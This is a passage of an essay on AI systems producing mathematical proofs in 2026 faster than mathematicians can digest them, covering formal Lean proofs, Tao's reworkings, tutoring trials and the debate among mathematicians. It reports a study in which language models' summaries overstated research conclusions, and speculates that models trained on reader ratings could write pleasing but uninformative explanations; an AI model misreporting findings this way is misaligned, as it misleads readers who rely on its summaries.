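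Most mathematicians can't read most of the results. At 200 hours each, the 13 or more problems that Wilton cares about would take at least 2,600 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Other experts could share the work, but Wu's reaction suggests that they all had the same long list at the same time. They also had students to teach and their own research to do, some of it presumably on problems that the model had just solved.

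### November and December

In November, checking proofs became much faster. Anthropic announced on 9 November that formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem now took 30 hours instead of 11 days. The startup Axiom Math formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. By 10 November there was also a formal proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had announced a proof in 2013, which grew to more than 500 pages.

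Readers can therefore expect to learn fairly soon whether the October proofs without Lean versions are correct, but knowing that a proof is correct is different from understanding it. Quanta Magazine noted that no human had fully understood the classification of finite simple groups, and a formal proof doesn't change that.

On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new AI-assisted results in order of how well people had digested them. The first two show that, in equations for the motion of fluids, a flow that starts out smooth can break down after a finite time, even when no outside force acts on the fluid.

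Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu wrote a human-readable proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, and released a Lean version. Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which add friction, came with a Lean version and a paper that was technically readable but still needed proper writing.

Experts could nevertheless see the general strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof, because it was one of the routes they had expected. As with Sauer's technique, this gave readers a starting point for understanding the proof. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution exists close to it.

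Tao put the Riemann hypothesis last. Its proof existed only as Lean code. His listing describes the result as the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to related functions. A very early look suggested that the proof used the full power of the Langlands program, a large set of ideas connecting different parts of number theory. Tao expected digesting the proof to take some time, but thought having a human author to talk to would help mathematicians. Volunteers in an online forum for Lean users began trying to extract the proof's strategy, but the moderators soon limited the thread to questions about Lean.

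The new boundaries near 7/8 had been out for only weeks when the proof made them obsolete as facts about the zeros. In late November, the October paper and its successors were still easier to read than the proof, because they explained their arguments in ordinary mathematical prose.

Calegari, blogging as Persiflage in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), compared Alpöge to someone who had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf. He later agreed with a commenter that the comparison made Alpöge sound too passive. But he thought it was good to have the book, since everyone could now try to read it, and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin".

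By 26 November, Anthropic had used Claude to reduce the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026). At 50 lines to a page, that is a drop from 348,000 pages to 1,520. A team could conceivably read that many pages, but the proof would still be written for a computer. Shortening a formal proof can remove repetition without showing which ideas matter, and it can make individual steps harder to follow.

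An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December. The conjecture says that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, and the papers construct spaces that don't. The main result has a Lean proof. Topologists at least have papers to read, which number theorists didn't have when Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

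## Whether AI can do the explaining

The AI systems that produce results faster than people can read them can also write explanations. If they could distill research as well as they generate it, people might be able to keep up.

An AI system can reduce the effort one reader needs to understand a paper (the *b* in Olah and Carter's formula), but the explanation usually stays in a private chat, so the next reader has to start again. Public distillation gives a whole field better concepts, notation or pictures, as happened with forcing. A system could be excellent at helping individual readers without making a field's ideas any less messy.

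Some experts already find AI valuable for their own understanding. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Baker describes using it to summarize recent developments and to understand ideas better. But many readers lack the training that Baker has to notice a bad answer.

### How faithfully AI summarizes research

A summary is the simplest help a reader can ask for. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for conclusions that were broader in the summary than in the original. For example, if a paper reports that 62% of the patients in a trial improved, a summary might turn this into a claim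 about patients in general, change "improved" to "improve", or recommend the treatment.

Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion of this kind were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had one. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts did, depending on what the researchers asked for.

| Model | Plain request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
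|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |

Asking for accuracy made all three models worse. Setting the models to produce less random text cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but people who use a chatbot through its website usually can't change that setting.

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of clinical research, written by experts for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee found that these summaries were not significantly broader than the articles themselves. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts'. A ratio of odds like this is larger than the corresponding ratio of percentages. For example, going from 20% to 65% multiplies the percentage by 3.25 but the odds by more than seven.

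A broader conclusion can still be true, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the evidence justified the broader conclusions. A change of tense will mislead few readers, but the most common change was more serious because it replaced a statement about some of the participants with one about a whole category.

These models are all well out of date, and the results are a poor guide to how their successors behave. ChatGPT-4o was worse than the older GPT models, but the newer ChatGPT-4.5 was better than ChatGPT-4o. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, although the estimate rose with each version. Greater capability evidently didn't fix the problem by itself, and how a company trains its models may matter just as much.

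In mathematics, leaving out a condition can change a result completely. Without its two conditions, for example, Connes's conjecture would be that different groups always have different algebras, which a pair of four-element groups disproves. A reader who saw a summary without the conditions would not understand why anyone had needed AI.

### What students know once the AI is gone

A tutor that answers questions can do more than a summary, but a student who gets the right answer with help may not have learned anything. Two trials using OpenAI's GPT-4 tested students afterwards.

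In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some classes practised with their notes and textbooks. Others used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, and a third group used a version that was given the correct solutions and offered hints designed by teachers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

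Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group during practice but 17% worse on the exam. Those with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better during practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam. The students who had learned less didn't realize it, much like the physics students who overestimated what they had learned from lectures.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They taught 194 Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons. Each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and the other in an active-learning class, the format that had beaten lectures in the earlier experiment. The median gain in test scores was more than twice as large after the AI lesson as after the class, and the median student spent 49 minutes on the AI lesson, compared with an hour in class.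 Students took the test straight after the lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later.

The design of the tutor probably explains much of the difference. Kestin's tutor took students through the material one step at a time, while the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial would give them an answer. GPT-4 also got only about half of the problems right in that trial. Current models rarely fail at school mathematics, which removes one source of harm, but a student who copies correct answers still isn't practising. Baker reports that some mathematicians are angry that their students use AI to avoid the struggle that prepares them for hard problems.

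For both of the better tutors, teachers who already understood the material had also written out the solutions and decided what students should see first. Nobody can do that for a new AI proof that no one understands yet. The trials are good evidence that AI can pass on knowledge people have already organized, so private help from AI may work best where someone has already distilled the material publicly.

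### A readable proof of Sendov's conjecture

AI has also helped with public distillation. A zero of a polynomial is a number at which the polynomial equals 0, and a critical point is one at which its slope is 0. Both can be complex numbers, which are points on a plane. Sendov's conjecture says that if all the zeros lie in the unit disk, which has radius 1 and is centred on 0, then every zero has a critical point within a distance of 1. The polynomial *z*⁵ − 1 only just satisfies the conjecture, because its five zeros lie on the edge of the disk and its only critical point is at the centre, a distance of 1 from each zero.

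Mathematicians had proved Sendov's conjecture for polynomials of degree 8 or less. Tao had proved it for every sufficiently high degree, but his method didn't easily show how high the degree had to be. In August 2026 Lech Mazur used an AI tool to prove it for all degrees, and Lean checked the proof. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the proof of Sendov’s conjecture*, wrote that the AI's version wasn't ready to publish as a paper. He spent several days simplifying it and connecting it with earlier work, with heavy AI assistance and some pen and paper.

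One case is short enough to give in full. Suppose a polynomial of degree *n* starts with *zⁿ*, has a zero at the centre of the disk, and has all its critical points at least 1 away from that zero. Apart from its sign, the slope at the centre equals both the product of the other zeros and *n* times the product of the critical points. None of the other zeros is more than 1 from the centre, so the size of the slope is at most 1. But the critical points are all at least 1 from the centre, so the size is also at least *n*. This is impossible, since *n* is at least 2.

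Other zeros need more work. Tao rotates the disk so that the zero is a real number *a* between 0 and 1. For *a* strictly between them, if there were no critical point within a distance of 1, it would follow that

1 ≤ ∫₀¹ (*a* + (1 − *a*²)*t*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*t*

When the degree is 5 and *a* is 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.81, so the assumption must be wrong. This argument works for all degrees up to 5. At degree 11, with the same *a*, the right-hand side is about 1.41 and there is no contradiction. For higher degrees the proof therefore derives a second inequality from the same assumption and shows that the two can't both be true.

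Tao's version uses hardly any advanced mathematics. It also proves a stronger conjecture by Phelps and Rodriguez, that the critical point is strictly less than 1 away except for polynomials like *z*⁵ − 1 and their rotations. Tao noticed this while reworking the argument, which makes it a good example of Olah and Carter's claim that explaining an idea well can change it.

The new version is also easier to check. *Sendov's conjecture in Lean*, the notes to a formal version of Tao's proof, reports 15,152 lines for that version and 92,816 for the original formalization, which doesn't cover the stronger conjecture. An auditor needs to read only 87 lines, with no local definitions, to see what has been proved. Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly all the code, while a human author made the mathematical decisions and reviewed its output.

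The difference in length doesn't mean the argument is six times simpler, because formal proofs of the same argument can vary a lot in length, and nobody has compared the two in detail. Part of the formal version also teaches a reader very little. For degrees 5 to 100, it relies on a numerical inequality that Lean checked using certificates generated by a program.

Several days is still quick. If Tao spent 40 hours, digesting all 372 of OpenAI's October results at that rate would take 14,880 hours, or about a year of full-time work for eight people. But Tao is one of the world's best mathematicians, he had already proved part of this conjecture, and the proof turned out to be elementary. His experience shows how much AI can speed up an expert who knows what a good explanation looks like, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could have done the work alone.

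### Fewer miracles in the Jacobian counterexample

Three weeks earlier, Tao had reworked another AI result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found by Anthropic's Fable model. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another, and always gives different outputs for different inputs that are close together, then it gives different outputs for any two different inputs. Fable's counterexample is a map of three variables.

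Anyone can check the counterexample with a brief calculation. Its formula fits on three lines, and three different inputs give the same output. But it works only if more than 1,200 coefficients cancel, and a general map of that degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao tried to explain it with as few "miracles" as possible.

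Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. If the cubic is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), any of its three factors could have been the linear polynomial, with the other two forming the quadratic, so three inputs give the same output. But as long as the linear polynomial's root differs from the quadratic's roots, a small change leaves no doubt about which root belongs to which polynomial, so nearby inputs give different outputs.

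This map has too many variables, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional set of inputs. Two complicated equations define the set, but it is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation, and it is the one remaining step for which he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

AI played a smaller part here than in the Sendov proof. Other people had already found a geometric explanation. Tao rewrote it for readers who know little algebraic geometry, and used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, gives simple properties that explain which terms appear in the formula, but not why they have those coefficients. Tao's calculation does produce the coefficients, although it may still feel mechanical to a reader.

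### Cheaper interactive diagrams

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, can now supply some of the rare skills that Distill's articles required. Tao began using these agents in July 2026 to build small programs that illustrate mathematical ideas.

In *Lean Grimoire*, Tao (November 2026) described rebuilding an interactive logic textbook he made in 2018. Readers play a game in which they combine statements by the rules of logic until they reach the conclusion they want. The new version can show the Lean proof that a player's moves are creating, and has a fantasy mode in which statements become potions. Tao rebuilt the textbook in a bit of spare time during an extremely busy autumn.

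The teaching idea was eight years old, and the agent only had to build a better version of it. This saves substantial time, because building was a large part of the 100 hours or more that Distill expected an article to take. A coding agent could also have built the sliders in Goh's momentum article, but someone still had to realize that readers should be able to change the two numbers they controlled.

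### Can models explain their own proofs?

On 27 November Tao discussed AI on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that models can't explain the proofs they generate. A longer account in Chinese, *陶哲轩谈AI数学证明与学术界变局* (地理漫游志, 2026), quotes his phrase "answers without insight, without understanding".

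Faisal's version is too strong if taken literally. Tao had relied heavily on AI to explain Mazur's proof. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, pointed out that OpenAI's August release also included a document in which the model reconstructed how each proof came together. Models can write explanations, so the disagreement is about how good those explanations are.

Tao blamed the companies for part of the problem. He said they treat proofs as a by-product of training and "do some minimal cleanup" before releasing them. According to Faisal, Tao also complained that AI-generated papers often explain their methods poorly and cite earlier work carelessly. A company could fix much of this by spending more on the write-ups, as OpenAI promised to do in October.

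Another of Tao's complaints would be harder to fix. He compared mathematics to hiking to a waterfall. Hikers draw maps, run into dead ends and sometimes notice a better waterfall in the distance. Using AI is like flying there in a helicopter with no windows, taking a photo and going home. Even a clear explanation of the finished proof would leave out what mathematicians learn while searching for it. In principle a model could report its own dead ends, but when mathematicians reworked the May proof, they found only a vague hint in the model's reasoning of why it hadn't made an obvious simplification.

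Tao expects people to take over after AI has found what he called the "first awful solution". He suggested that mathematicians might become more like chefs than hunters, preparing what someone else has caught.

Judging what to keep and what to leave out matters more when distilling research for the public than when helping one person. A reader with a question has already decided what matters, and can ask again if the answer doesn't help. Someone distilling a 199-page proof has to decide which two or three ideas the rest depends on, and discard a first explanation that is merely adequate. A model that kept its first attempt, or couldn't distinguish the key ideas from the routine steps, would have trouble doing that.

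### How to test an explanation

Companies train models on mathematics partly because answers are easy to mark right or wrong, as 地理漫游志 notes. The proof assistant Lean makes this easier still. Nothing similar exists for explanations, so a company training a model to explain proofs would first have to decide how to score its explanations. People are bad at judging how much they have learned, so a model trained on readers' ratings, the obvious choice, could end up writing explanations that readers love but learn very little from.

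Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, and a poorer one now that machines can produce them without that understanding. Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants mathematicians to define "motivated explanation" more precisely. Motivating a step usually means giving readers a reason to try it before they see that it works. Counting Tao's miracles, the steps that readers couldn't have seen coming, gives a rough measure of how well motivated an explanation is. The count depends on the reader, since a step that surprises a student may be obvious to a specialist.

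A better test would measure what readers can do afterwards. Recall is the easiest thing to measure, but someone who has read the short case of Sendov's conjecture might be able to reproduce it from memory alone.

Transfer to a new problem is more demanding. One such problem is to find how close the nearest critical point must be to a zero at the centre. A reader who understood the argument can see that *n* times the product of the critical points' distances from the centre is at most 1, so at least one distance is no more than *n* to the power −1/(*n* − 1). For degree 5 that is about 0.67, well below the conjecture's bound of 1. Someone who had only memorized the proof would probably get stuck.

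The most convincing sign that people have learned an idea is new work that builds on it, such as the disproof of the sum-product conjecture that followed within weeks of the May result. But such work is slow to appear and depends on luck, because some ideas lead nowhere however well people explain them. AI is also making this sign less reliable. Someone can now ask a model to extend a theorem and publish the result without understanding either, so a long list of follow-up papers no longer shows that anyone has learned the idea.

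The Turkish exam tested whether students could solve problems without help, which is close to transfer, and a similar test could work for research. Graduate students could be randomly assigned to read the AI's original proof of Sendov's conjecture, Tao's version, or a version a model wrote on its own. They would all have the same amount of time, and a few weeks later would answer, without AI, questions like the one about the nearest critical point. If students who read the model's version did as well as those who read Tao's, that would be good evidence that AI can do public distillation.

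If 30 students read each version for 10 hours, the trial would take 900 reader-hours. That is feasible for an elementary proof. For the 199-page paper on the zeta function, there may not be 90 people in the world who could take part and haven't already read it.

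## Mathematicians' arguments over results that nobody understands

Mathematicians agree that an explained proof is better than an unexplained one, but in 2026 they disagreed about how much an unexplained proof is worth. Some thought an unexplained proof was a useful start, others thought it was hardly progress, and several of the most eminent argued that it could leave a field worse off than if the problem had stayed open.

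### Bessis on theorems and concepts

When Bessis criticized the "theorem economy" in April, AI systems were solving short research problems rather than famous conjectures. He was mainly worried about how mathematicians judge one another, and he used his own career as an example. His most innovative paper introduced definitions that made a new theory easy to express and its main theorem straightforward to prove. He never submitted it to a journal. He then used one of the definitions to solve a classical conjecture, which permanently raised his standing. He called the self who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions.

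Bessis thought that rewarding mathematicians for theorems had worked as long as solving hard conjectures required new concepts, since concepts are much harder to judge directly. The software engineer Sean Goedecke invented the "Goedecke set", which contains every whole number whose digits add up to a prime. The set is well defined, but nobody has any reason to care about it. Goedecke (2026) pointed out in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* that it can take decades to find out which concepts matter. If AI can prove theorems without producing useful concepts, a new theorem is no longer evidence of one.

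Bessis's main example was Maryna Viazovska's work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which earned her a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Contributors to Mathlib had spent years on a formal version. The startup Math Inc drew on their work, stopped communicating, and later announced that it had finished. Its 200,000-line proof had no clear definitions or general lemmas that other projects could reuse.

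Someone could still turn the code into good library mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician, calls this canonization and says it is slow work that can change the definitions and sometimes the theorem. But Math Inc had already taken credit for being first. Patrick Massot, an expert on formal proof, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into "a giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less glamorous projects. Bessis documented the volunteers' anger but didn't report how many gave up.

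He also imagined a disaster for the public image of mathematics, in which a company proves the Riemann hypothesis with two million lines of Lean and anyone who complains looks like a sore loser. He didn't expect exactly this to happen. The actual proof came seven months later and had 17.4 million lines. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalled that someone at dinner the night before had asked whether a proof was still several years away.

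### Tao on scarce and abundant proofs

Tao gave a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July and turned it into an essay in August. He asked his audience to suppose that AI would soon be able to do a reasonable share of research, and to consider what they wanted from mathematics. He listed possible answers, including solving problems, building theories, training students and creating works of lasting beauty.

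These goals used to advance together. Someone working on a hard problem would develop a technique, others would learn it, and eventually it would reach students through textbooks. The number of solved problems was therefore a fair measure of progress on the other goals. Tao expected this to break down under Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable once people target it. AI companies have a strong incentive to target the number of solved problems because solving them makes for impressive announcements.

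Tao then tried to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving, revising the goal each time he found a way to meet it and still fail. If the goal is just to produce solutions, many will be wrong, so someone has to verify them. A verified proof may be incomprehensible, so it also needs a clear explanation. Even a clear paper does little if nobody absorbs it, and the best results need to become part of the standard theory. AI was speeding up the early stages much more than the later ones, and Tao called the resulting backlog "proof indigestion".

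Tao also warned that an AI's prose can be too smooth. Human authors who struggle with a step tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers then know to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but working through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. His experience suggests that some difficulty can help readers, but he is an unusual reader, and others may have given up on Bourgain.

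Tao concluded that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be incomplete as mathematics, though Tao didn't dispute that such theorems are true.

By October his criticism was stronger. In *Math 2.0*, a public lecture at Caltech three days after OpenAI released its 372 results, Tao (2026) described problem solving as a proxy that was "largely accurate in the era of proof scarcity" but had since become misaligned. He said that optimizing it blindly was now "actively harmful". He had originally planned a talk called "Machine Assisted Proof" for May, but changed it significantly because of recent events. But in November he told an audience at Harvard that the future of mathematics was "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

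### Litt on how progress could stall

In August OpenAI held a meeting on the future of mathematics and asked Daniel Litt to describe a future that everyone would like to avoid. Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who had explained the May proof, assumed that AI would become reliably better than people at mathematics and described how progress might stall anyway. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) stressed that the scenario wasn't a prediction.

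In his story, universities go on rewarding papers and solved conjectures after AI has made both easy to produce. By 2027 the best career strategy is to use AI like a slot machine, letting it choose conjectures, solve them and check the work. An author can produce several correct papers a day without reading them or learning anything. By 2028 formal proofs are easy to produce and have fixed many errors in the literature. But some of them differ from the papers they are meant to formalize, so mathematicians can trust the old theorems more than the ideas behind them.

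Litt doubted that people would always have to check formal statements, because he saw no reason why models couldn't learn to do it. If he is right, the shortage of expert auditors might disappear while people understand even less of the new mathematics.

Litt's earlier essay, *Mathematics in the library of Babel*, takes its name from Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible book. Such a library would have a correct proof of every provable theorem, surrounded by countless near-copies with mistakes, and owning it would teach nobody any mathematics. A collection of Lean proofs is far more useful because Lean rejects proofs with errors, but somebody still has to decide which of the correct proofs are worth reading.

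### The Fields medallists and Cohn

On 11 September Tao (2026) posted *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao and Viazovska. It grew out of a week of discussions, and Tao regretted that they hadn't had time to consult more people. Two days later it had almost 5,000 signatures, by Goedecke's count.

The medallists compared famous problems to landmarks and lighthouses. Mathematicians cared about solving them because a solution was a sure sign of new insight, which other people then digested. Supervisors also chose problems for their students mainly to build the students' skills. In both cases the answer was useful partly because of the work that led to it and the work that followed.

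If an AI system supplies the answer, that work may never happen. The medallists warned that mass-producing true-or-false verdicts "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Ideas from AI also need mathematicians willing to develop them and pass them on. Without such people, the medallists wrote, the "human transmission chain" would be lost. They thought AI could also speed up genuine understanding, and that much would depend on who controlled it.

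The declaration is about a page long and doesn't name a field that has suffered this kind of damage. It also combines two complaints that need different remedies. Companies could fix rushed papers and missing citations by spending more time on each release. That wouldn't resolve the other complaint, because even a well-written solution would use up a problem that a student might have learned from.

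Four days later Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, gave a fuller argument in a guest post on Tao's blog, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026). He began by arguing that other people need understanding from mathematicians as well as answers, because people who don't understand a subject usually can't tell which question would help them most.

Cohn then argued that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively. A good teacher or book can help, but learners have to question the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves. A community therefore has to do an enormous amount of work to absorb a discovery, even after its author has explained it well. His example was Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Cohn hadn't studied the proof, so he supposed for the sake of argument that it was valid. If so, it would be a magnificent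 personal achievement, but it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully.

Cohn described a list of open problems as an invitation. People who accept it benefit from the community's guidance, and in return they help others understand the solution and suggest new problems when they can. Cohn had tried for years to solve the problem whose solution won Viazovska the Fields Medal. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him new things to work on, and he considered it a clear gain for everyone, including him.

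AI companies often accept the invitation without doing much in return. Cohn called many AI solutions "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications, though they may contain important new ideas. Someone else has to go through them, and mathematicians give less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it. He noted that human work often starts as slop too, but that people try not to leave it that way.

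Cohn's argument supports a more modest conclusion than the medallists' warning. He wrote that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", which still makes it slightly better than nothing. He also hoped that working through one would be easier than solving the problem from scratch, and the solution would save some work if so.

### DeMillo and Lipton on unreadable proofs

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three people who wrote the 1979 paper on proofs as messages, called OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution" in *The Industrialization of Noise* that November (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). They thought Tao hadn't gone far enough. In their view, an unreadable, unmotivated proof by a machine "fails to function as a proof at all".

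DeMillo and Lipton gave three reasons, beginning with definitions. Euler's formula says that a solid with flat faces satisfies *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, which gives 2. But a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Euler hadn't thought to exclude such shapes, and mathematicians argued about the right definition for another hundred years. DeMillo and Lipton expected AI systems to make similar mistakes when translating a question into Lean.

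With formal proof, Euler would have found the problem much sooner, because Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove his formula for a definition of a polyhedron that included picture frames. The remaining danger is that a model will choose a definition that makes the theorem too easy, which a statement audit is meant to catch.

They also objected that Lean is software and can have bugs. They reported that in the summer of 2026 Lean had accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem, and that a separate checker had missed the error too. People are likely to notice a false result that famous. DeMillo and Lipton were more worried about an error in an obscure lemma that thousands of later proofs depend on. Proving a result again by a different method helps guard against such errors, and so does reading the proofs.

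DeMillo and Lipton's strongest argument was that mathematicians value a proof largely because they can use its techniques elsewhere. They wrote that a proof's usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it, only whether the result has been verified.

This describes well what an unread proof lacks, but a proof that only shows a theorem is true is still useful to anyone who needs the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton accept long, boring calculations and machine-assisted case analysis, which also establish facts without teaching readers much. The theorem would be just as certain if we called its Lean file something other than a proof.

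### Why an unexplained answer can help

A counterexample can be useful before anyone understands where it came from. People could check Fable's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture with a short calculation, and after that nobody had to spend another year trying to prove the conjecture for three or more variables. Most people who worked on the unit distance problem had also been trying to prove something false.

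Learning that a conjecture is true usually changes less than learning that it is false. Information theory measures the information in a message by how surprising the message is. If experts are 95% sure of a conjecture, DeMillo and Lipton's single bit gives them about 0.07 bits of information when it confirms the conjecture and about 4.3 when it refutes it. Mathematicians already think the Riemann hypothesis is probably true and have proved many theorems by assuming it. A proof would turn those theorems into established facts, but it wouldn't send many people in a new direction.

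Some people were more impressed by AI's ideas than Bessis or Cohn had been. In September Amit Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, wrote that the AI systems he had used were "already producing beautiful new ideas", well beyond quick calculations. He remembered fellow students who understood mathematics only slowly and eventually gave up on research. He thought every mathematician would now find out what it was like to be unable to keep up. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch (2026) of MIT considered AI's results "extremely exciting" for mathematical knowledge, though they also saw serious drawbacks. They expected mathematicians to interpret and connect what AI produced.

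The day after the October release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called it one of the biggest days in mathematical history. He wrote that apparently no human had yet understood almost any of the proofs, and that the race to understand them had just begun. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, and their nine-year-old son was taunting her that a robot had solved it. DeMillo and Lipton described the release as unprompted, but Aaronson noted that OpenAI had acted on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten.

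Moshkovitz had already started reading. Aaronson quoted her text messages, which called the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state two of the paper's key claims, and it assembled them from passages all over the paper. The proof used a strange new code built recursively, and she still thought a more natural code might work. She could also imagine a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas that AI could help check and carry out.

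András Juhász of Oxford addressed the medallists' side more directly in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). Many mathematicians, including Juhász, fear for their jobs, and he argued that public statements often confuse this fear with the purpose of research. He wanted to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but he saw no reason to leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

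### When a solution could do harm

Whether an unexplained solution does harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a good explanation of a result is worth *V* to a field, and that people have a probability *p* of finding one in the next ten years if the problem stays open. After an AI solution, the probability is *q*. If knowing the answer is worth *T* by itself, the field is worse off when

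*T* + *qV* < *pV*

The table uses invented figures, with *V* set at 100.

| Problem | *p*, if it stays open | *q*, after an AI solution | Change in expected understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, with no promising approach | 5% | 60% | +55 |
| Specialized, and nearly solved | 70% | 30% | −40 |

With these figures, an AI solution to the famous problem helps even if the answer is worth nothing. In the specialized case, the answer would have to be worth more than 40 to make up for the lost understanding. The formula leaves out what people would have learned from failed attempts, so it understates the value of open problems.

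Harm is therefore more likely in small fields, where a few people are close to a solution and nobody else is interested enough to digest the AI's version. Litt had noticed some "last mile" AI results, which finish a problem soon after other people have done deep work on it.

In practice *p* is hard to estimate. *Even more on AI and math* discusses two open problems that its author, a computer scientist, posted in 2015 and mentioned to colleagues for years. The author wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried to solve them. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made only partial progress for the author, but a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, then used the same model to solve one of them. A problem can stay open for a decade because it is hard or because hardly anyone is working on it, and a solution takes away much less in the second case.

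### Do people stop looking for better proofs?

According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao told the Caltech audience that proofs nobody has digested contaminate the subject, because people lose interest in looking for other routes. Bessis's unwritten theorem and Thurston's early papers on foliations had similarly put people off.

The best historical example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a plan for it in 1972 and declared it finished in 1983, though one part took another two decades. Calegari (2026) wrote in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that the achievement "cooled a lot of the interest" in finite groups. Most mathematicians moved on once the best-known problem was solved, even though good questions remained. John Conway's favourite was why the Monster, an enormous and exceptional group, exists.

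This is one mathematician's judgement about a field outside his speciality, and he gave no figures. It also doesn't show that people left because the proof was difficult. They may have left because the main problem was solved, and they might have left just as quickly after a short, elegant proof. Calegari wanted mathematicians to stop declaring subjects dead and to reward the people who went on exploring them. He didn't think the classification should have stayed unfinished.

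Mathematicians sometimes honour second proofs. DeMillo and Lipton pointed out that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found an elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are, half a century after the first proof. Four experts made their own proof of the four colour theorem because they didn't trust the existing one.

In 2026 an AI solution often prompted people to look for a better argument. Tao simplified the proof of Sendov's conjecture, Ji found a shorter route to a weaker form of the zeta theorem, and Moshkovitz had a more natural approach in mind within a day of the release. Someone published or spoke about the work in each of these cases, so they are weak evidence about the hundreds of less famous results. A fair test would compare how many people worked on similar problems before and after AI solved some of them, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

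### Will students run out of problems?

Research students usually start with a problem that their supervisor thinks is manageable. Bessis observed that much published research serves both to find new results and to keep the research community in practice. If AI can solve most manageable problems, students may have to begin with ones that are too hard for them.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Tao reported in his congress essay that at least one system produced an essentially correct, readable answer to seven of the ten. The systems used models publicly available in May and cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. They could presumably solve many of the easier problems that supervisors give beginners.

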